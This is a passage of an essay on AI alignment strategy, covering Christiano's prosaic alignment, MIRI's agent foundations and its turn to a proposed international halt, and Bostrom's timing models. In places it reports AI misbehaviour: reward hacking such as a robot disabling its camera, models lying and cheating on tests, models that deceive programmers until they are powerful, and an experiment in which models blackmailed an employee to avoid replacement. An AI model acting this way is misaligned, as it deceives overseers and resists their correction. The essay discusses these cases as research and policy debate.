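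Christiano also had a mathematical reply to the objection that too many details were unknown. If there are four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different safety method, a researcher who picks one has a 25% chance of choosing correctly. Knowing the right design in advance would therefore make the work at most four times as valuable. In general, the limit is one divided by the probability of the most likely design. That can be a large loss, but it's a poor reason to do nothing. Christiano acknowledged that an unlucky researcher could still achieve far less than this average suggests.

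MIRI's researchers doubted that anyone could align prosaic AI, meaning AI built with existing techniques. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that nobody will ever solve a problem. He added that if they were right, strong evidence would still be valuable because it might persuade developers to change course or cooperate.

His own approach was to train machines to reason in ways that people approve of. In the example of the cost-cutting planner, a manager can't check a plan for the whole firm, but she can answer a small question, such as whether a contract lets the firm use a supplier's server. Engineers train a model to answer small questions as she would. Many copies of the model then divide up a larger question and combine their answers, and the engineers train a new model to produce the combined answer directly. They repeat the process with the new model, which can handle larger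 questions.

Yudkowsky thought this hid the hard part. Each copy would imitate the manager imperfectly, and thousands of small oddities might interact in ways that nobody had approved. Christiano hoped that rough accuracy would be enough. He reasoned that a machine needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them, and that one that is nearly right about what they want will ask them what to do and let them correct it.

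Christiano also had a less demanding idea of success than MIRI. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* explains that MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody would ever create an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligent beings in at least as good a position as people were in when building them.

### Five problems for ordinary engineers

Christiano also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which restated the concern for engineers who had no interest in superintelligence. The paper focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. It used the example of a cleaning robot to introduce five research problems and suggested simple experiments on each.

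| Problem | Example | Possible experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Have a program move a block through a room of simulated vases without telling it to avoid them |
| Avoiding reward hacking | The robot earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera | Give a program a way to falsify what it observes |
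| Scalable oversight | The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it can't ask about every object | Reveal the reward in only a tenth of the training attempts |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Put avoidable disasters in a simple simulated world |
| Robustness to distributional shift | The robot learns to clean offices and uses the same methods in a factory, where they are dangerous | See whether a speech recogniser knows that it is unsure when a recording is noisy |

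Someone who agreed with Ng about superintelligence could still want a robot that didn't break vases. Experiments like these also provide the feedback that Karnofsky wanted, because researchers can measure whether a method reduces the number of broken vases, and another laboratory can check the result.

An experiment on a weak machine can't establish how a strong one will behave. In MIRI's own agenda for machine learning, published the same year and covering eight research areas, Taylor et al. (2016) insisted that solutions must also work for much more capable systems. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long term if it worked only because the system didn't know some discoverable fact or couldn't think of a particular strategy. For example, a robot that has never found out how to switch off its camera will pass a test for reward hacking, but a more intelligent robot with the same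 reward may fail it.

### Dewey's argument with MIRI

Dewey, who had left FHI, was leading Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety by 2017. Part of his job was to judge how much support MIRI's mathematics deserved. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), he examined the part of it that tries to describe how an ideal agent should reason and decide. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for this work, and he settled on a simple version:

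1. People may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes could cause a catastrophe.
4. Designers therefore need that account before they build the system.

Dewey accepted that people might lose the ability to intervene and that existing theories were unsatisfactory. Soares, replying for MIRI, thought Dewey's summary of the argument was decent but changed its third step. His point was that early design mistakes that seem small can make a system extremely hard to align later. Similarly, in the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C chose a way of marking where a piece of text ends that was still causing security holes decades later. Soares did not think an AGI's code had to be free of bugs. He expected most serious flaws to either stop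 the system from working or make it so obviously misaligned that its developers would know not to use it, though they might not be able to fix it in time.

Dewey's main objection was that the theory probably wouldn't apply to the first advanced AI systems. He put the chance that it would at about 25%. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to find or fix a fault in a real AI system. The closest thing to such a set was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and engineers didn't seem to have applied it. An approximation simple enough to run on a computer might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

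Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He preferred the example of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The theorem helps engineers justify and understand their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to do the same. Another reader compared MIRI's work to temporal logic, which programmers use to state exactly how several processes should share data. Temporal logic helps them avoid particular mistakes, though it doesn't describe the whole program.

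These replies defend something more modest than what Dewey attacked. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) separates the claims that people have made for the work. Some supporters hope it will make researchers less confused about AI in general, while others hope for a theory precise enough to build an agent from. The lack of successful axiomatic descriptions is a more serious problem for building an agent than for clarifying concepts.

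Dewey also thought it was a bad sign that so few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers. They generally understood the papers, and some were impressed by parts of them, so he doubted that poor communication explained the lack of interest. But he was also fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a major advance in philosophy, even though few philosophers had taken it up, which suggests that good work can lack expert support. Soares's comment didn't address the lack of support from AI researchers. Another commenter noticed that Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers, who included Christiano and Amodei, all had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they might share blind spots.

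Dewey's remaining objection was that Christiano's kind of research looked more promising, and he was about 75% confident of this. If a machine could learn to reason in ways that people endorse, formal theory would have little to add. Soares replied that developers would struggle to improvise a way of directing a system's reasoning late in the project. Without theory, they would have to make important design decisions by trial and error.

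A commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise than MIRI's, since he was already writing code for it, and that MIRI would eventually meet many of the same problems. For example, a logical inductor can be unreliable in ways that resemble the failures of a machine learning system.

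Dewey added that if the lack of theory was dangerous, weaker systems would probably show some informative failures, and researchers could then return to the theory. He made an exception for machines that behave well until they are powerful, which was the kind of case that worried MIRI's side. A goal may match what people want while a system is weak and stop matching as it becomes stronger, and a system that understands its programmers may have a reason to mislead them.

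After his first two objections, Dewey estimated a 20% chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to 10% after accounting for the alternative research. He still wanted somebody to fund the work at about its existing scale, because few others would pay for it and a 10% chance of solving such a problem is valuable. He was mainly arguing about how much of the field's effort should go elsewhere.

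### Services instead of an agent

In 2019, FHI published a criticism of its own founder's view of superintelligence. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* argued that people had been imagining superintelligence as a single mind with goals instead of looking at how engineers develop AI. Engineers build systems for particular tasks, such as translating a document or testing a design. As they automate more of AI research, progress speeds up, which could produce something like Good's intelligence explosion without any program that rewrites itself.

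Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". The services would be comprehensive because developing a new service is a task that services can do. A firm trying to cut costs could use one service to forecast spending, another to propose savings and a third to check the proposals for harm, and its managers would choose among the proposals. Each service would have a limited task, budget and deadline. The service that proposes savings would have no reason to take over anyone's servers, since it would have no use for them after delivering its list.

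Drexler acknowledged that people could misuse the services and that somebody could still build a dangerous agent. But he thought highly capable services would probably come first, and that people could use them to study and defend against agents. He also accepted that some services would act as agents within a limited task.

The usual reply is that customers want agents. Managers who review every proposal are slow and expensive, so a firm that lets its planner sign contracts will often beat one that doesn't. In the debate over Karnofsky's criticism, a commenter pointed out that a program that only advises stock traders will lose to one that trades within milliseconds. Language models have also made it easy to turn a tool into an agent. A programmer can ask a model what to do next, have other software do it, and show the model the result.

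This reply shows why people would build agents, but not that they would build a single agent with one lasting goal. A firm may let software book flights but not want it to run the company. How much of Drexler's picture holds true depends on how much customers are willing to delegate, and competition gives them a reason to delegate more.

### How this became the largest approach

Companies had a commercial reason to work on existing systems, because training models with human feedback improved their products. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and engineers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Raters preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Christiano and his colleagues also saw the method as a step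 towards supervising stronger machines.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, describes this history in *What just happened?* (2026). DeepMind's safety researchers used human feedback to train a chatbot called Sparrow, which helped the company develop Gemini. An early Anthropic paper presented building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo, who is hostile to all this work, thinks alignment research became almost indistinguishable from making AI more capable, and that it sped up the AI race.

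Christiano has argued that feedback made little difference to ChatGPT, because ordinary training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Ngo has good evidence that safety researchers improved the companies' products, but weaker evidence that many of them deceived themselves about their reasons, since someone who sincerely agreed with Christiano would have run the same experiments.

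By 2025, most technical safety researchers worked on existing systems or their close successors. In that year's count, organisations that mainly studied or tested trained models, such as the British government's AI Security Institute, had more than 25 times as many people as those working on agent foundations. Google DeepMind's safety plan used Christiano's idea of having models help people judge other models. FAR.AI, a safety research institute, reports in *AI in 2025* that its December alignment workshop attracted more than 300 people, nearly four times as many as the Puerto Rico conference.

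Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by then. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone worried about the risks left the industry, so they can do more good inside it. He also puts the chance of things going well at roughly 50% even if people remain reckless.

Researchers do some of this work to persuade people as well as to make models safer. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced, and some did. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have "something to describe to policymakers". An experiment can provide such an example without measuring how often a model would behave that way in ordinary use.

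Not everyone who favours this approach thinks it is going well enough. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, March 2026) judged that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. But it also judged that alignment wasn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes, and that models remained vulnerable to people who try to make them misbehave.

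Part of Anthropic's approach is to have models do alignment research, and according to Ngo it has pushed hard for this over the past year. He objects that a model better at alignment research will also be better at making AI more powerful. He reports in the opening post of *What just happened?* that one of Anthropic's most senior alignment researchers told him the best way to track the company's progress on alignment was to use Claude and see how aligned it was. A model would pass that test even if it behaved well only because it was too weak to gain from misbehaving.

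## The case for not building superintelligence

In *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Nate Soares says today's AI systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. He spent about ten years looking for a technical way to keep machines safe once they could succeed. He no longer expects anyone to find one in time, and he wants governments to stop everyone from building superintelligence.

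### How MIRI gave up on a technical solution

Soares was a little more hopeful in June 2015, just after he became MIRI's director. He said in an online question session that he could see only two ways for things to go well. Somebody could build an aligned machine powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous ones, or countries could coordinate on a very large scale so that developers could take their time. He thought both looked hard, but he called the aligned machine "slightly more promising". He also said that international coordination was neglected and that he wanted many more people to work on it. MIRI kept working mainly on the technical problem for another eight years.

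*MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) announced new research alongside the mathematics of agent foundations, and Nate Soares explained its purpose in *2018 Update* (2018). Engineers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers to improve the results a little at a time. This can produce a very capable system without anyone understanding how it works. MIRI wanted a different foundation for general AI, one that people could understand and direct from the beginning, and its researchers wrote software to test their ideas.

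Soares called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you add eight to infinity, but a student today can learn the answer from a textbook. He thought people were still confused in this way about "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system.

MIRI kept most of this work secret because a discovery about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory, however, eventually helped people invent machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own discoveries would resemble. Soares expected secrecy to make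 it harder to recruit researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors.

In 2018 he wrote that nobody in the group expected the research to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. It was progressing too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. He didn't know whether the researchers had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was wrong.

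The reason MIRI's research failed matters for its present position. If the subject was too difficult, the failure is evidence that nobody will solve alignment soon, but if one small group did the work badly, it is much weaker evidence of that. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right because MIRI published so little of the research.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it decided to put policy first, communication second and research third, and announced this in early 2024. GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which made them more pessimistic about finishing the technical work in time. They were also surprised by how reasonably politicians and the public reacted to warnings about extinction, including an article in TIME in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. MIRI still thought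 its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan was even less likely to. One colleague disagreed and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, partly because regulators would need technical standards.

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods or understanding remotely like today's, everyone will die.

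### The argument and its weak points

The case for an international halt has four premises:

1. Current methods can't reliably give an AI system the goals its makers choose.
2. Nobody will know how to do this before companies build superintelligence.
3. People could not recover from getting it wrong.
4. If only the careful developers stop, the others will carry on.

If all four are true, somebody has to stop every developer at once, and only governments acting together could do that.

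In 2018, Soares supported the first premise with an analogy to evolution. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but it produced people who enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent might similarly select the cost-cutting planner for saving money but produce a planner that pursues a different goal, which happened to coincide with saving money during training. Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, all on MIRI's technical governance team, add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that engineers can't read a system's goals from its billions of numbers or edit them by hand. They point out that models still lie to users and cheat at tasks even though developers try to prevent it.

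This is good evidence that training is unreliable, but weaker evidence that a more capable model would have a lasting goal it would fight people to achieve. A model that cheats on a programming test may have learned a habit that appears only in such tests.

The second premise depends on timing. In *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025), an account of its position, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if this were still twenty years away. Christiano and others hope that AI systems can do much of the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that this might work if companies became far more cautious. But they argue that the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, and that by the time a system is strong enough, people already need to know whether they can trust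 it.

The third premise is that a machine with the wrong goals would prevent people from correcting it. Soares asks readers to take the book's title the way they would take "if our bus goes over that cliff, we'll die". He grants that a tree on the way down might save the passengers, but says people should stop the bus before they argue about the exact odds.

Many people think he has mistaken a manageable problem for a catastrophe. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, sees "zero chance" of AI destroying humanity, according to Exame. Karnofsky is also far from the book's view, giving roughly even odds of things going well. Scher and colleagues therefore make a case that doesn't depend on doom being nearly certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every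 task. They argue that no government would accept a 10% risk of extinction from anything else.

This weaker argument can persuade many more people, but it requires comparing a halt with the alternatives. Someone who expects a 10% risk has to ask what people would lose by halting, how likely the halt is to hold, and whether a careful project could reduce the risk to 1% instead. These questions don't arise for someone who expects certain death, since almost any alternative is better.

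### Four possible futures

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and list about 400 related research questions. They rate the responses using their own judgement, and say they are writing on behalf of MIRI's governance team, not MIRI as a whole.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
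|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The American government races to build superintelligence first | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments mostly leave companies alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The sabotage scenario could slow AI without any trust between countries. However, companies would have to protect their systems well enough to keep out terrorists while still leaving foreign governments able to see what they were doing and interfere.

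Barnett and Scher's immediate request is for an "off switch", the laws, institutions and technology that governments would need to stop dangerous projects everywhere. Someone who thinks a halt is unnecessary today could still want governments to be able to order one. The "low" ratings in the first row are more debatable, because they seem to describe a halt that works. A failed attempt could lead to one of the scenarios in the other rows, with less trust than before.

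### What governments would have to do

Six months later, Scher and colleagues drafted the agreement itself. The United States and China would lead it and persuade or pressure other countries to join. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years.

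The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors watch the training.
- Below 10²², there are no restrictions.

People could continue to use existing models. But the limit on training new ones would be low compared with the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

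Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored building. The H100 is a common Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have physical access to the monitored chips, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant ways of checking them remotely.

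An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At half that speed, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would need roughly four years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster would pose little threat of crossing it. But the same cluster could reach the lower limit in about two weeks, so governments would need other evidence to catch smaller unapproved projects.

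Limiting chips is not enough, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would be 81 times lower after four years, and the same 16 chips could do in less than three weeks what takes them four years today. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect, but allow work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

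Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. The team thinks this monitoring is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Restrictions on research are still the hardest part to enforce, since a new algorithm can start as an idea in a notebook and needs no factory. Countries that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and other countries might eventually disrupt their projects by any means available.

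The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might ask for several years of success at solving alignment problems, wide agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and a single, internationally monitored project to build it.

### Cheating and the concentration of power

The usual objection to an agreement not to build superintelligence is that somebody will cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a small number of suppliers. They admit that a covert state project could still succeed, and that the agreement would be less effective if new methods needed fewer chips. In that case, world leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

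Each year brings more chips and better algorithms, which is a reason to halt early if anyone is going to halt at all. But advocates of an early halt have to persuade governments that haven't yet seen much harm. If the halt later looks pointless, those governments may refuse a second one when they need it.

A halt could also give governments dangerous powers. They would watch researchers, control the most powerful computers and decide which kinds of AI people could study. The United States and China would initially control the agreement's governing council. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse because, without a halt, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, which between one and ten people might control.

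That comparison is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. The handful of people could rule the world through superintelligence only if it obeyed them, and MIRI's team thinks it probably wouldn't. Someone who thinks alignment is easier has more reason to fear those ten people but less reason to want a halt.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what timing would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, because it might save them from dying of disease and old age.

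In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be about 33%.

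People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom assumes people have 40 years left on average, which gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying in any year. The last column shows the chance of a successful launch after a one-year wait, multiplied by the 97.5% chance of surviving that year.

| Risk if launched now | Chance of benefiting from a launch now | Chance of benefiting from a launch in a year |
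|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 54% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |

In this example, the best choice is to wait until the risk has fallen to about 20%, which takes about nine years if it starts at 50%. Bostrom's fuller models include other factors, such as how much people prefer benefits sooner, and the best wait in them is usually less than ten years.

The 2.5% annual death rate overstates the harm of short delays. By Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, less than 1% of the world's population dies each year. His models spread deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are young enough to survive a short delay. With a death rate of 0.8%, waiting would be worthwhile in the example until the risk was about 7%. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so this correction matters less for long delays.

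Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's arithmetic and still want a halt, because under his model, never launching is also the best choice if the risk starts close to 100% and research barely reduces it. They disagree with him much more about how fast safety research can go. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can experiment on a finished AGI, so in many cases he recommends building one quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. MIRI's team wants to stop before anyone trains such a system, because once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains one.

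Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to the conclusion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads the paper as an argument for faster AI development and calls support for that "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom replied to a critic under the paper's online version that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

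Bostrom also worries that a pause could go wrong. Countries might exempt their armed forces and move AI research into secret military projects, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Companies might keep improving hardware and algorithms during a pause, then make a sudden and dangerous leap when it ended. MIRI's agreement is meant to prevent such a leap by restricting chips and research as well as training. Its supporters don't want a permanent ban either. MIRI has said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares would like people to make themselves more intelligent first.

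### A ban, a pause or a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. When the institute called for a pause in 2023, it had specified a length of time instead of conditions.

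The heads of the companies asked for less. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a global slowdown in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised to give independent auditors permanent access to his company's systems, equal to that of its employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right".

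| Proposal | What would stop | When it could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's slower pace | Nothing, but companies would advance more slowly | It never stops |
| Bostrom's pause | Wide use of a finished AGI | After months or a few years |
| The 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| The agreement by MIRI's team | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | When alignment methods have a long record of success, perhaps after decades |

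Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, wants a ban on superintelligence and argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong, because extra years help if researchers use them to make progress, though very little if MIRI is right that the field is mostly working on the wrong things.

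Miotti would prohibit only superintelligence, which sounds much milder than MIRI's agreement. But nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. A government could wait until a system was obviously dangerous, which may be too late. It could instead set a limit low enough to be safe, as MIRI's team chose to do, but that would also stop many harmless models.

Some people building these systems accept much of MIRI's argument. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay, warning that the companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes his colleague Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher in 2020. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Company staff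 who believe this can justify continuing their work on the grounds that others would build superintelligence anyway. That is the fourth premise, which MIRI uses to argue for an agreement.

Politicians are divided. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and in the United States Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Trump rejected the call for new controls. Miotti sees it as a sign of momentum that Vice President JD Vance told companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein", but Vance also called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for action before there is another warning shot.

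MIRI's leaders had not softened their position by then. Soares, now its president, told Exame that the United States and China should treat AI chips like nuclear weapons material, with known locations and international monitoring. He thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to stop any company or other country from going ahead alone. This assumes that they would enforce it beyond their own borders. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

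Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their whole agreement at once. They propose starting with transparency and measures that build trust, then adding restrictions as political support grows. Amodei's auditors could help with that first stage, even though he has asked only for a slower pace.

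## Does theory written in advance apply to the systems that were built?

MIRI's researchers proved theorems about ideal reasoners before anyone knew how engineers would build advanced AI. Engineers then built it from neural networks, which learn from examples and feedback and have no axioms or utility function that anyone can read. People still disagree about whether the theorems can help make such networks safe.

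Nobody at MIRI expected to copy a theorem directly into a working system. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, quotes an email in which Yudkowsky described three stages, using the off switch as his example. First, people realise that a safe off switch is an unsolved problem. Then somebody solves it for an idealised machine with unlimited computing power. Much later, somebody finds a version that works with the machine learning techniques then in use. Yudkowsky expected only simple ideas to remain useful by that stage, and wrote that "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later".

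Soares agreed that practical AI systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He thought the theory mattered anyway, because a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work well either. He suspected that his real disagreements with the sceptics were about how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of advanced AI arrives first. *MIRI update and fundraising case* describes MIRI as relatively pessimistic about alignment without that understanding. Basic research has not so far changed which kind arrives first. Deep learning did, and MIRI said in 2020 that its search for a different foundation had largely failed.

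If Soares is right about the difficulty of alignment, the failures that theorists found in ideal agents should appear in trained models too, and simple fixes should stop working as models become more capable. Later theorists should be able to drop some of the unrealistic assumptions, until engineers can use the results. If the sceptics are right, the theorems should lead mostly to further theoretical work, while engineers find and fix problems by experiment.

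### Open Philanthropy's reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to find out how good MIRI's mathematics was. It asked for work by newer staff, to learn what another new researcher might contribute, and MIRI sent five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Four were written papers, each reviewed by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers and one or two outside academics. The fifth, logical induction, was still confidential, so Dewey and Christiano reviewed a presentation of it. The staff and advisers then spent a day discussing the results.

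The advisers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". As a whole, it was about what they would expect from an intelligent graduate student working unsupervised for one to three years. They also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten of those years have passed, and the most capable systems still use deep learning.

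MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about whether it had. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic.

Two of the papers show how people can miss the value of results by reviewing them separately. One gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logic, so that the probabilities of two statements that can't both be true never add up to more than 1. The other gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. Soares agreed with reviewers that neither paper was compelling by itself. But the simplest ways of doing the two things were incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. According to Open Philanthropy's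 *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), one adviser did notice the conflict and thought it might become more interesting than the paper under review.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It decided on $500,000 for one year. It had strong reservations about the research but wasn't confident in its own assessment, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and in detail.

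A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was about half of MIRI's budget. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* says the main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found such a researcher who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists another grant to MIRI of $2,652,500 over two years.

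One enthusiastic reviewer is weak evidence that a theory will apply to real systems. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It had become more confident only that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

### What became of the theorems about reasoning

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff were working on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009, according to MIRI. The obstacle is that a machine that acts only on proofs can't prove that a successor using the same axioms is safe. One paper from the 2016 review came closest to a practical product by adding limited self-reference to the proof-checking program HOL.

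This was the paper that impressed people. An outside reviewer knew of no earlier system in which a program could reason about a program that checks proofs about another such program, and so on to any chosen depth. The reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. But nobody had tried the method on a program that updates itself, and a component for checking the proofs inside HOL seemed to be missing. Soares said he hoped to encourage people who verify software to make tools for systems that change themselves, and that he had never wanted to build AI out of theorem provers.

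One of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the obstacle would matter, since AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb and use logic only when it was useful. The adviser added that if it did matter, makers could give a machine enough extra axioms to approve some large but finite number of successors. Soares replied that this treated a symptom, and that he wanted to know why the best theories of reasoning fail when a reasoner thinks about itself.

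The adviser was right about the systems that exist. Companies test a new model before it replaces an old one, and they don't require a proof from the old model. The question behind the obstacle, how to trust a successor more capable than whoever is judging it, is still open. But Löb's theorem is not what makes that question hard for these systems.

Nayebi (2025) describes a related limit in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. No general procedure can determine whether an AI agent modified by an attacker will ever stop accepting correction, because the same procedure could determine whether any computer program will eventually stop, which is impossible. Nayebi proposes checking only a limited number of steps, which a computer can do reasonably quickly. Like the adviser's suggestion, this replaces a permanent guarantee with one that people might be able to use.

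Logical induction had a clearer effect on MIRI's funding than on engineering. Soares wrote in 2016 that the progress had already suggested ideas in decision theory, but the algorithm is too slow to use on practical problems. An adviser's criticism of one of the earlier papers also applies here. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if its confidence is appropriately low, but even a system that will eventually reason well may be certain of something false today. Engineers can directly measure whether a model's confidence is justified when it has ten seconds to answer, by checking whether about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

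### Robots that learn to avoid interruption

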